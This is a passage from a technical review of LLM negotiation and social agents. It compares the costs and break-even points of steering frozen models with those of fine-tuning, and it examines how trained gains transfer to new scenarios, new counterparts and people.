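The reported increases are 55 to 75% of the predicted ones, probably because many negotiations end before the turn limit. With Gemini, four candidates is a sensible maximum, because using ten takes about 2.5 times as many tokens and adds only 0.60 to the gain, well within the margins of error. The relative increase in tokens was smaller with Llama, where six candidates took only about ten times as many as the plain agent.

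### Delay

Liu and colleagues point out that the simulations can run in parallel, so extra candidates need not make the agent slower. But the messages within each simulation must be generated one after another. Before its first reply, an agent moving second must draft its candidates and then wait for up to eight simulated messages. If each model call takes three seconds, that reply takes up to 27 seconds instead of three. This delay may be acceptable by email but would be awkward in a live chat.

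ALSO can avoid most of this delay because the judge's score for one turn doesn't affect the choice of strategy until two turns later, so the agent can write its next message while the judge scores the last one. Best-of-N with a trained scorer is also fairly quick, since the drafts can be generated in parallel and then only need scoring.

### What training used

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with their self-play method, OMAR, on eight H100 data-centre processors. Reinforcement learning used about 3,200 training samples, once each. Each participant could speak up to five times, so two-party conversations would produce up to 32,000 messages. Judging the finished conversations took at least 3,200 calls to GPT-5. Running eight processors for a day would use 192 processor-hours and cost $576, assuming $3 per processor-hour.

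Li and colleagues compared ALSO with the trained methods DSI and AMPO. The roughly 2,000 conversations collected for those methods would have needed about 2,000 judge calls, at one call per conversation. ALSO makes that many calls in its first 100 conversations.

### The break-even point

If two methods work equally well, training becomes cheaper after

break-even number of conversations = training cost / saving per conversation.

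Fine-tuning saves the difference between what the frozen method and the trained model cost per conversation. For example, if training costs $2,000 and the frozen method needs 4 cents of extra inference per conversation, training breaks even at 2,000 / 0.04 = 50,000 conversations.

Fine-tuning can cost more than steering if the model needs frequent retraining. If it needs the same $2,000 of training every 10,000 conversations, training costs 20 cents per conversation and saves only 4 cents, so fine-tuning never becomes cheaper. How often a changing counterpart makes retraining necessary therefore matters as much as the price of a single run.

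The result changes again if each retraining reuses the old data and costs only $300. Retraining then adds 3 cents per conversation, less than the 4 cents that fine-tuning saves, but the net saving is so small that recovering the original $2,000 takes 170,000 conversations.

A cost comparison should subtract any up-front cost of the frozen method, such as a prompt search or a trained scorer, from the cost of fine-tuning. If one method gets better results, the comparison should use the cost per extra success. A method that costs 4 cents more per conversation and succeeds 5 percentage points more often costs 80 cents per extra success, which is cheap for a car sale but expensive for a reminder about a library book.

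### The same calculation with 2026 prices

OpenAI lists these prices for its GPT-6 models, per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Repeated input from a cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

The Sol and Luna prices date from 22 September 2026, according to Yotta Labs (2026). Training Qwen3-8B on Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines, has cost $0.44 per million tokens since 17 July 2026 (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). Huynh, writing on another cloud provider's blog, estimates that for small models Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting processors directly.

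The lengths below are assumptions. Each side sends 20 messages of 50 tokens, every call includes 1,000 tokens of instructions, and the judge writes 300 tokens each time. The judge reads the whole conversation again on every turn, so over 20 turns its input is

20 × 1,000 + 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 41,000 tokens,

and its output is 6,000 tokens. With GPT-6 Sol this costs 8.2 cents for input and 6 cents for output, or 14.2 cents per conversation.

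The alternative is to train Qwen3-8B to imitate 2,000 conversations. GPT-6 Sol writes both sides of each conversation and judges it once when it is finished, which costs 18.7 cents per conversation, or $374 in total. Each conversation provides 20 examples for the side being trained, totalling about 40,000 tokens. Three passes through the data use 240 million tokens and cost $106. The table is based on the assumptions that Qwen3-8B writes the messages at the same running cost under both methods, and that the same GPT-6 model supplies the training data and does the turn-by-turn judging.

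| GPT-6 model | Collecting data | Training | Judging saved per conversation | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | $1,870 | $106 | 71 cents | 2,800 conversations |
| Sol | $374 | $106 | 14.2 cents | 3,400 conversations |
| Luna | $19 | $106 | 0.71 cents | 17,500 conversations |

Astra costs five times as much as Sol, but the break-even point barely changes because the higher price raises the cost of both the training data and the judging. With Luna, it takes much longer to recover the fixed training cost of $106.

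These totals leave out failed runs, testing and staff time. Ten training runs instead of one would move the break-even point with Sol to about 10,000 conversations. At these prices, staff time may easily cost more than the computing, and adding $3,000 of it to a single run would move the break-even point to about 24,500 conversations with Sol and 440,000 with Luna.

Reinforcement learning requires more judging. Scoring 3,200 conversations once each with Sol would cost about $29, but scoring every turn, as SocialRL does, would cost about $450. Batch processing can reduce this cost. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for batches with GPT-6 Astra. Because batches return results later, they suit judging finished conversations but not live ones.

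Caching can also reduce the cost of turn-by-turn judging. If Sol's judge reuses all the text it has already read, the cost falls from 14.2 to about 7.5 cents, including OpenAI's higher rate for storing text in the cache. A cache usually works only for text that matches an earlier prompt from the start. ALSO adds its strategy to the character's description, so if the description comes before the conversation, every change of strategy makes the agent's model process the conversation again at full price. Putting the strategy at the end would avoid this but might change how well the model follows it.

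Simulation is more expensive than judging. With four candidates, Gemini used about 253,000 more tokens than the plain agent. If that figure is for one negotiation, the same number of Sol tokens would cost $0.51 if all were input and $2.53 if all were output. Training that cost $480 would then pay for itself within 1,000 negotiations, provided it produced the same gain. With Luna, the extra cost would be 3 to 13 cents, and the same $480 would take between 3,800 and 19,000 negotiations to recover.

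### Falling prices

Prices like these fall quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. The decline slows from 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches that score to 32% a quarter two years later.

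This makes the usual break-even calculation too favourable to training. Take the earlier example with 50,000 conversations a year. At a constant 4 cents each, the frozen method's extra inference costs $2,000 in the first year, which is enough to pay for the training. If the price falls smoothly by a factor of 13 each year, the extra cost over all future years adds up to only

50,000 × $0.04 / ln 13 ≈ $780.

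Training never breaks even at that volume. It would need more than about 128,000 conversations a year, or still about 77,000 at the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year for older performance levels.

The cost of training may also fall, particularly if most of it comes from having another model write practice conversations. But training compute won't necessarily get cheaper. Tinker raised its price for Qwen3-8B by 10% in July 2026, from $0.40 to $0.44.

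The thirteenfold figure is also uncertain for social tasks. It comes from benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and a model that matches an older one on those may be worse at judging a conversation. Estimates vary widely with the measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold for some levels of performance.

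Some price cuts apply to an existing model, so an operator gets them without changing anything. According to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens on 30 July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Luna cost half as much, but an operator who uses it has to switch models and check that the judge or simulator still works.

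### Which models customers can fine-tune

The calculation matters only if the model's owner allows training. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages, as OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't create new training jobs |
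| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can't create new training jobs |

Even customers who still have access to fine-tuning can't train OpenAI's leading models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a forum discussion from May 2026, a user reported that supervised fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on 23 October. If the user's list was complete, the shutdown would leave customers with no OpenAI model to train with reinforcement learning.

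Google and Anthropic offer more access, at least to businesses. Tessl, a software company, reported after OpenAI's announcement that customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. These services may cover only some versions, so a buyer should check that the exact model is available, and for which kind of training, before planning to fine-tune it.

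Open-weight models are the dependable option for fine-tuning, because anyone with enough computing power can train them. Size is less of an obstacle than it was. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Tinker had added Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. But for most people who want the strongest closed models, the practical choice in late 2026 is between ways of steering a frozen one.

### When the base model is retired

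A fine-tuned OpenAI model stops working when OpenAI retires its base model. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster shutdown. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. GPT-4.1 nano, which customers could fine-tune, lasted 18 months.

Training has to break even within these lifetimes. In the $2,000 example, a trained model that runs for 16 months has to handle about 3,100 conversations a month to reach 50,000. If the training finishes six months after the base model's release, the model has to handle 5,000 a month. The next base model needs its own training, though the old conversations may still be useful.

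Developers who steer a frozen model also have to move to new models. They can reuse their prompts, but they have to retest them, along with any judge, scorer or simulator that has changed. They can also lose the tools they use for this work. OpenAI scheduled both its Evals platform, which customers used for testing models, and its stored reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers had to move their tests and prompts elsewhere.

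Nobody can withdraw open weights that a company has downloaded, so the company can decide when to retrain. Keeping an old model avoids the expense of retraining, but a stronger base model may raise scores more than the training did, as happened in the bargaining tests by Oh and colleagues.

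## Testing transfer to new scenarios and new counterparts

A break-even calculation is useful only if the gain measured in testing also appears in deployment. It may not, because the model will be used in situations and with people that weren't part of its training.

New scenarios, new kinds of task and new counterparts need separate tests. Suppose a model learned to buy second-hand bicycles from a seller played by Qwen. Buying a sofa from the same seller would test a new scenario of the same kind, agreeing on a holiday rota with colleagues would test a new kind of task, and buying a bicycle from GPT-5.5 or a person would test a new counterpart. The model might negotiate well for the sofa and still do badly with a person.

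Each test also needs a result for the untrained model, since some scenarios and counterparts are harder for everyone. A useful measure is

share of the gain kept = gain over the untrained model in the new conditions / gain in the training conditions.

Suppose training raises a model's goal score from 5 to 7 with the counterpart used in training and from 4 to 5 with a tougher one. The trained model scores 2 points lower with the tougher counterpart, but the untrained model also scores 1 point lower. Training adds 1 point with the tougher counterpart, compared with 2 with the original, so half of the gain transfers.

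### Unseen scenarios for ALSO

ALSO's selection network normally learns within a single conversation. Li and colleagues tested whether what it learned in some scenarios would transfer to others. They split SOTOPIA's hard scenarios into two groups, trained the network on one group, and used it without further training on seven scenarios from the other. It reached an Overall score of 3.60 and a goal score of 7.14, compared with 3.17 and 6.79 for a network that started from scratch in the same seven scenarios.

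A benefit is plausible because a new network has so few turns to learn from. But each average comes from only seven conversations, one per scenario. The variation in scores in the paper's larger experiments suggests a standard error of about 0.2 for the difference in Overall and more than 0.8 for the difference in goal score. The Overall gain is therefore suggestive, but the goal gain could easily be due to chance.

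The from-scratch result also looks low. In another small test, ALSO averaged 3.91 across all 14 hard scenarios. If the same version scored 3.17 on these seven, it would have needed to average 4.65 on the other seven, far above any other average in the paper. Either chance lowered the from-scratch score, which would exaggerate the benefit of training, or the two tests used different settings.

The two groups of scenarios came from the same benchmark and used the same list of strategies, so this tests transfer only to new scenarios. Training the network in advance also removes one of ALSO's advantages, which is that it needs no practice conversations.

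### New kinds of task

*SocialRL* tests fine-tuned models more broadly, using AgentSense, a separate benchmark of 1,225 scenarios based on film and television scripts. Many of the scenarios involve more than two people, and some require a character to infer information that nobody states. The table compares goal success on AgentSense with goal success on new scenarios of the kind used in training, averaged over four counterpart models.

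| Model | New scenarios of the training kind | AgentSense |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.5% to 52.3% (+21.8) | 46.3% to 68.1% (+21.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% to 52.3% (+10.0) | 58.4% to 66.7% (+8.3) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.8% to 54.7% (+3.9) | 73.3% to 80.5% (+7.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% to 59.6% (+7.2) | 86.0% to 87.2% (+1.2) |
| **Average gain** | **+10.7** | **+9.6** |

On average, the models kept about 90% of their gain. More than half of the average gain on AgentSense comes from Gemma, which had the lowest starting score. Llama gained very little, but it started at 86.0%, not far below GPT-5.5's 91.7%. Other kinds of training also helped on AgentSense. Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.4 points from imitation and 5.7 from *Sotopia-RL*.

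The scoring may account for part of this success. Both columns use the yes-or-no goal score, which depends on the counterpart's explicit agreement. A model that has learned to finish by getting a clear "yes" will do better on any benchmark scored this way, even if it is no better at understanding people. That habit is useful in a sale but matters less when the goal is to comfort someone.

Oh and colleagues tested their fine-tuned buyer against a DeepSeek seller in nine markets. The buyer had trained in only one of them, with GPT and Gemini models as sellers. Its gain came almost entirely from the four markets with several products, one of which was the training market. Eight of the nine markets, including the training market, allow deception. The result is therefore better evidence of transfer to a new seller than to new markets. Oh and colleagues don't report results against the training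 sellers, so we can't calculate what share of the gain the buyer kept.

### The same model with four counterparts

*SocialRL* also reports each counterpart's results separately. The table shows goal scores from 0 to 10 on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios. All rows use Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | With Qwen2.5-7B | With Qwen3-8B | With Qwen3.5-35B | With GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.38 | 4.03 | 4.58 | 4.18 |
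| Imitation of GPT-4o | 5.17 | 3.94 | 4.49 | 5.11 |
| *Sotopia-RL* | 6.92 | 4.68 | 4.43 | 4.34 |
| *SocialRL* | 6.34 | 6.06 | 6.03 | 5.54 |

*Sotopia-RL* scores 1.75 points higher than imitation when the counterpart is Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.77 points lower when the counterpart is GPT-5.5. A test with only Qwen2.5-7B would also rank *Sotopia-RL* above *SocialRL*, although *SocialRL* leads by at least 1.2 points with each of the other three counterparts.

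Compared with the untrained model, *Sotopia-RL* training raised the score by 1.54 points when the counterpart was Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.65 when it was Qwen3-8B. With the two stronger counterparts, the score changed by −0.15 and +0.16, both small enough to be chance. Imitation training, by contrast, helped only when the counterpart was GPT-5.5.

The hard-subset results show that the ranking of methods can depend on the counterpart, but they are weak evidence that *Sotopia-RL* learned to handle Qwen in particular. Its reinforcement learning stage trains on single replies, without a live counterpart. A weaker model such as Qwen2.5-7B may also be easier to win over with the kind of message that the reward model scores highly. The hard-subset pattern also disappears on the larger set of 259 new scenarios, where *Sotopia-RL* gained more with GPT-5.5 (8.0 percentage points) than with any other counterpart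 and beat imitation by 60.5% to 57.9%.

Only Qwen2.5-7B shows the even gains across counterparts seen for *SocialRL* in the table above. The next table averages the gains of all four trained models.

| Test | Gain with the three Qwen counterparts | Gain with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 259 new scenarios | +10.8 percentage points | +10.5 percentage points |
| AgentSense | +9.5 percentage points | +10.1 percentage points |
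| SOTOPIA, all scenarios | +1.12 out of 10 | +0.35 out of 10 |
| SOTOPIA, hard scenarios | +0.96 out of 10 | −0.01 out of 10 |

On the hard scenarios with GPT-5.5, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 1.36 and left Llama's about the same, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma's from 7.05 to 6.22. Both drops are at least three times the standard error across repeated tests, although the repeats all use the same 14 scenarios.

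One explanation is that the trained models learned tactics that fail when a difficult scenario is combined with a strong counterpart. Another is that the scoring changes, since the first two rows use the yes-or-no goal score and the last two use SOTOPIA's 0-to-10 scale. A trained model might secure more explicit agreements without achieving more of its goal. Scoring the same conversations both ways would help separate these explanations.

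*SocialRL* lists all four counterparts as training opponents but doesn't make clear which models trained with which counterparts, so GPT-5.5 may not have been new to the trained models. The tables show how evenly the gains are spread, but they can't show how much a model's performance drops with a new counterpart.

### A trained buyer and an unfamiliar seller

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* separates training from testing more clearly. Its buyer, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, trained on 802 products against a seller that was a frozen copy of the same model. The tests used 128 other products, first with the same seller and then with GPT-5.4, which was not used in training.

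The reward for a deal is

(buyer's budget − price) / (buyer's budget − seller's cost),

when the budget is above the cost. No deal earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. In one test the buyer had $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and ended up paying the full $56, for a reward of 0. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and bought the cologne for $30, for a reward of 26 / 32.76, or 0.79.

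| Buyer | Training seller: reward | Training seller: deals | GPT-5.4 seller: reward | GPT-5.4 seller: deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 30B model | 0.013 | 73% | −0.274 | 61% |
| Trained 30B model | 0.766 | 92% | 0.408 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 92% | 0.182 | 91% |

The trained buyer kept 91% of its gain over the untrained model when it negotiated with GPT-5.4 instead of the training seller (0.682 of 0.754). This overstates how well its bargaining transferred, because much of the gain with GPT-5.4 came from learning to stay within a budget, which transferred almost perfectly. The untrained buyer offered more than its budget in 32% of negotiations with GPT-5.4 and lost a full point each time. If such penalties counted as zero, the gain from training would be about 0.65 with the training seller and 0.36 with GPT-5.4, so the buyer would have kept about 55%.

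Some of the remaining loss is due to GPT-5.4 being a tougher seller. A GPT-5.4 buyer with no special training against either seller earned 55% less reward when it faced GPT-5.4 instead of the Qwen seller. The trained buyer's reward fell by 47%, so this comparison gives little sign that it had overfitted to the seller it trained with.

The deal rates, however, suggest that the trained buyer partly fitted its behaviour to the seller it trained with. It closed 92% of deals with that seller and 75% with GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4's own rate as a buyer hardly changed between the two sellers. During training, the buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and the seller began to walk away. The buyer then raised its offers and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of deals. It was probably learning how hard it could push this particular seller, and GPT-5.4 evidently walks away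 more readily.

The paper reports 0.408 both as the trained buyer's average reward and as its average share of the gain in completed deals. They can't both be right if a quarter of the negotiations failed. If 0.408 is the share for completed deals, the average reward is about 0.31. The same correction would lower GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer to 0.17, so the trained model would still be well ahead.

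The trained buyer also did better than GPT-5.4 against sellers instructed to beg (0.695 versus 0.380), insult the buyer (0.499 versus 0.126) or refuse almost every offer (0.117 versus −0.001). These sellers used the same Qwen model as in training, so the tests cover new seller behaviour but not a new seller model.

### Training with a partner that also learns

If a fixed partner encourages narrow tactics, the partner can be trained too. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate models at once, one for each side of the conversation. Both learn from the same conversations, but each has its own reward and weight updates. In 30% of training rounds, one model is paired with an older version of the other, so that neither adapts only to the other's latest version.

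They compared this with training against a fixed partner in Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls that the players value differently. The rules determine the payoff, and both players get nothing if they don't agree. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B reached agreement, followed by its average payoff across all games, with failed games counted as zero.

| Training partner | With the training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
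|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen3.5-9B | 90%, 0.68 | 79%, 0.29 | 60%, 0.19 | 56%, 0.34 |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86%, 0.53 | 88%, 0.52 | 86%, 0.53 | 46%, 0.30 |
| Learning partner, first model | 97%, 0.55 | 95%, 0.56 | 98%, 0.57 | 72%, 0.50 |
| Learning partner, second model | 97%, 0.79 | 93%, 0.63 | 93%, 0.57 | 71%, 0.49 |

The first row is the best evidence here of a model fitting to its training partner. Its average result fell from 0.68 with that partner to 0.19 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's skill can't explain a drop that large, since the other three models in the table all averaged at least 0.53 with it. The same experiment with a 4-billion-weight model showed no drop, with an average result of 0.23 with the fixed training partner and 0.24 with DeepSeek.

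Training with a strong fixed partner worked much better than training with a weak one. The model that trained with DeepSeek did just as well with GLM-5.2, which it had not encountered in training. Training with a partner that was also learning improved results slightly more. When playing with DeepSeek, the first model from the joint training reached agreement in 98% of games, compared with 86% for the model that had trained with DeepSeek. But it got less value from each agreement, so the average result rose only from 0.53 to 0.57.

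Wang, Cai and colleagues write that jointly trained models do as well with new counterparts as with each other. This is roughly true of agreement rates, but the second model's results fell from 0.79 with its training partner to between 0.57 and 0.63 with new counterparts, apparently because it had learned to take advantage of the first model.

The last column is harder to interpret. The paper treats poor results between two copies of a model as a sign that the model had been exploiting its partner, but two firm negotiators can also fail to agree. DeepSeek, which had no training on this game, agreed with its own copy in only 75% of games.

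### From self-play to people

An early test with people used the same game. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself, fine-tuned it on the games with above-average scores, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They varied how much the players' interests conflicted by setting each player's reward to

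own points + λ × the other player's points.

When λ = 1, the players share a goal; when λ = 0, each tries to maximize only its own points; and when λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss. Sixty crowd workers then played 1,175 games with models from different rounds of the first two versions.

| Reward | With itself: before | With itself: best | With people: before | With people: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
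| Own points only | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Common goal | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

When playing with people, the model kept 76% of its gain if it played for its own points and 61% if the players shared a goal. The second figure is lower partly because people had already helped the untrained model, for example by telling it which items to propose.

Much of what transferred was basic competence. Before training, GPT-3.5 reached a valid agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games and often invented items or broke the rules. Training nearly eliminated the rule errors, but Liao and colleagues found no sign that it taught negotiation tactics. Current models start with far more basic competence, so self-play can add less of it. Subtler skills may not transfer as well.

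Training failed when the players' interests were strictly opposed. The models reached more agreements with copies of themselves but didn't improve against GPT-4, and preliminary tests suggested that they would routinely fail to reach agreements with people. Two copies of a model can settle into a way of playing that works between them but that other players don't follow.

The results with people also show that self-play scores are a poor guide to when to stop training. In the common-goal version, scores with people peaked and began to fall before the tenth round. In a related experiment, Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on games written by GPT-4 and then added self-play. Between the second and third rounds, its self-play score fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, while its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6.

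Hackenburg and colleagues largely avoided this gap by training and testing on conversations with people. That requires thousands of human conversations before training begins, and few projects can collect that many.

### What helps training transfer

When a model practises with several counterparts, how they behave may matter more than how many there are. In a second experiment, Wang, Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to make sales calls about cars and persuade customers to accept a follow-up contact. They tested it on 500 new customer profiles, with three calls to each. The simulated customers in the test shared no weights, prompts or scoring rules with those in training.

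| Customer used in training | Share of customers who agreed in at least one call |
|---|---|
| None (imitation of real calls only) | 62.8% |
| Three fixed frontier models | 64.2% |
| Fixed Qwen3.5-9B, trained on real calls | 78.8% |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on real calls and still learning | 89.6% |

Training with the group of three, which included DeepSeek, did 20 points worse than training with DeepSeek alone and hardly better than no reinforcement learning. The model may have had too few conversations with each customer to learn from any of them, or this may have been an unlucky training run. Either way, adding more models to the group does not guarantee transfer.

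The cleanest comparison in the table is between the two Qwen customers, because they began as the same model. Letting one of them keep learning added 10.8 points. That customer was rewarded for acting like a realistic customer rather than for refusing the salesperson, which probably helped keep it useful for practice.

A reward that a program can verify removes one obstacle to transfer, because the model can't learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, but the model can still learn to exploit its counterpart's. If a seller sometimes gets confused and accepts less than its cost, a buyer may learn to cause that confusion, which won't work on a more careful seller. To guard against this, the training of the 30B buyer used a program that intercepted any seller message that broke the cost limit. A verifiable reward isn't enough by itself, though. In Deal or No Deal, the payoffs were exact, but the model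 that trained with a fixed Qwen partner still did badly with DeepSeek.

Transfer should also be easier when training teaches habits that make sense with almost anyone. Hua and colleagues found a possible example in the negotiators they trained on four kinds of task. When the models received a bad offer, they tended to reject it, explain the problem and suggest an alternative, usually in polite language, rather than move towards the offer. The researchers trained a separate model for each task, so this isn't a test of transfer. But the habit emerged under four sets of rules, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the details of one game.

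The most dependable safeguard is to measure transfer during training, using three separate groups of scenarios and counterparts. The model practises with the first group. The developer regularly tests it on the second and keeps the version that does best there, which would have revealed the decline that Liao and colleagues saw with people. This selection makes the score on the second group slightly too favourable, so the reported result should come from the third, which nobody has used for any decision. If the model will talk to people, the third group should include people. Even a few dozen conversations with them can show a failure as large as the drop from 5.8 to 3.6.

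## Testing whether gains last when the counterpart changes

Most of the transfer tests used unfamiliar counterparts that kept reacting in the same way, but real counterparts may change. A buyer who gave way last month may hold firm after hearing what other customers paid, and a colleague may stop offering help after one broken promise. A method that passes a transfer test can still lose its gain when this happens, because keeping the gain also requires detecting the change and responding before the delay does much harm.

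ALSO and the simulation method keep adjusting during use, which their developers present as a major advantage over training. The theory only partly supports this claim, and few experiments test it directly.

### No policy is best against everyone

Liu and colleagues prove that in each of their two negotiation games, no single policy is best against every counterpart. A policy is a complete rule for choosing each move, and it can depend on everything said so far.

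The proof starts with any policy and constructs a counterpart that defeats it. With 1,000 possible opening messages, a seller's policy sends its least likely one at most 0.1% of the time. The counterpart is a buyer who accepts any affordable price that comes with exactly that message and rejects everything else. A seller who always sent the message with a price of 63 would earn the full 20 points, but the original policy earns at most 0.02 on average.

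More realistic buyers can cause the same problem. Suppose one buyer accepts any opening price up to 60 and walks away from anything higher, and another does the same with a limit of 50. The seller should ask the first for 60 and the second for 50, but has to name a price before knowing which buyer it is facing.

Liu and colleagues use this result to argue for adapting during use instead of relying on a policy learned in advance. But the proof applies to both approaches, because a frozen model with simulation or strategy selection also follows a policy. A trained model can also adapt without changing its weights. It can open cautiously, then change its approach after reading the reply, and it can use the record of earlier episodes if its prompt includes them. The proof rules out a perfect policy, but a trained policy might still do well against most of the counterparts it meets.

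Liu and colleagues also tested seven prompts against one another in the buyer-seller game. Six made the model cunning, desperate, rational, fair-minded, emotional or inclined to play tit-for-tat, and the seventh told it to brainstorm strategies. They ran all 49 pairings, with the model in both roles and moving both first and second. No prompt was consistently the best. This result is more useful than the proof for choosing a prompt, because it shows that the best choice can depend on fairly ordinary differences in the counterpart's style.

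### What models learn from the record

In another test, two Gemini-2.5-Flash models played the buyer-seller game for 20 episodes. Before each episode, the prompt listed the earlier prices and rewards and included an instruction to reflect on them and improve. For each pair of prompts, Liu and colleagues compared a model's average reward in the first five episodes with its average in the last five. In most cases, the average barely changed.

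This is weaker evidence that the models failed to learn than it may seem. A deal divides a fixed 20 points, so if both models learned equally well, neither would earn more. Testing each model with a counterpart that couldn't learn would show whether it had improved.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) comes closer to that test by using bots that follow fixed rules. People adapted to the bots and beat both overall. Against one bot, they became over 20 percentage points more likely to repeat a winning move. The language models hardly changed their play, beating one bot but losing to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more when another round was more likely (37.6% of the time, compared with 27.4%), while the models' rate stayed at about 38%.

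*Social Behaviour and Strategic Adaptation of LLMs in Multiplayer Sequential Games* reports that Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B changed their strategies in a bluffing game when they could see the full history and talk to each other. Communication accounted for most of the effect. But a change of strategy isn't necessarily an improvement, and both models are small.

Simulation made better use of the record. It beat the counterpart that estimated the agent's private cost or budget, and consistently earned more than two others that also adapted. One received three suggestions from a critic before each episode, and the other looked up a bad decision and several good ones from earlier episodes. Simulation also kept its advantage when the counterpart's cost or budget changed at random before every episode. These results are encouraging for a frozen model, but they don't show how much of the advantage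 came from adapting as the counterpart changed, because the method may have chosen better moves from the start. The researchers could check this by repeating the test with the same counterparts but preventing them from learning.

Li and colleagues found that the same strategy's average reward under ALSO changed from turn to turn. This reward drift could similarly reflect timing, an adapting counterpart or, in part, chance. They don't state how many conversations each average includes. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average over two conversations has a variance of 0.005, so chance alone could produce drift at the lower end of the reported range (0.004 to 0.015). If each average included dozens of conversations, chance would explain very little of the drift. Repeating the measurement with a scripted counterpart that never changes its rule would separate the effect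 of timing from that of adaptation.

### What a regret guarantee covers

The simulation method is based on fictitious play, a learning rule with a mathematical guarantee. In the rule's basic form, a player counts how often the counterpart has made each move, uses those frequencies to predict the next move, and chooses the response with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose a seller with a cost of 43 asks for either 50 or 60, while the buyer secretly writes down the most it will pay. They trade at the seller's price if it is within the buyer's limit. If the limit was 60 in four of the past ten episodes and 50 in the other six, asking for 60 earns an average of 0.4 × 17 = 6.8. Asking for 50 always earns 7, so the seller asks for 50. *Smooth* fictitious play adds random noise to these estimates, which makes the seller harder to predict.

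The guarantee concerns external regret, which is

the total reward from the best single move, repeated every round against the counterpart's actual moves − the total reward earned.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret of smooth fictitious play after T rounds is at most C × √T, where C depends on the number of available moves. This holds even if the counterpart keeps changing. Playing four times as many rounds doubles the limit on total regret and halves the limit on average regret per round. The limit is loose for short interactions. With C = 1, it would allow a regret of 4.5 over 20 rounds, in which the most anyone could earn is 20. The proof applies only to games with a fixed list of moves, not to negotiations in free text.

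A larger problem is that the best single move may be a poor standard. Suppose the buyer's limit is 60 for 20 episodes and then 50 for the next 20. The table shows what different sellers would earn. For simplicity, the two sellers that use fictitious play start by asking for 60 and add no noise.

| Seller | First 20 episodes | Last 20 episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks for 50 | 140 | 140 | 280 |
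| Always asks for 60 | 340 | 0 | 340 |
| Fictitious play | 340 | 0 | 340 |
| Fictitious play, with old evidence losing 10% of its weight each episode | 340 | 84 | 424 |
| Asks for 50 after three refusals | 340 | 119 | 459 |

Fictitious play would lower its price only after 29 refusals, because the 20 early successes still count in full. Even so, its external regret is zero, since no single price would have earned more than 340. Giving older evidence less weight, as ALSO does with its running scores, cuts the delay to eight refusals.

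External regret also ignores how the counterpart would have reacted to different behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Say that a player earns 5 for defecting while the other cooperates, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating while the other defects. Over ten rounds against a tit-for-tat player, who opens by cooperating, the results are:

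| Policy | Reward | Best single move against the same counterpart moves | External regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 + (9 × 1) = 14 | Defect, earning 14 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 10 × 3 = 30 | Defect, earning 50 | 20 |

Always defecting has no external regret, yet it earns less than half as much as cooperating. The external regret in the second row is calculated as if the counterpart would have kept cooperating through ten defections, which tit-for-tat would never do. *Policy regret* corrects this by comparing the player's reward with what another policy would have earned if the counterpart had reacted to that policy. Always defecting has a policy regret of at least 16.

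The same mistake is easy to make in a conversation. After a hostile exchange, a firm reply may look like the best response to what the counterpart wrote, even though a friendlier opening would have led to a different exchange. A method for repeated dealings should therefore be judged by its total reward with counterparts that react, not by external regret alone.

### Inferring a rule or a character

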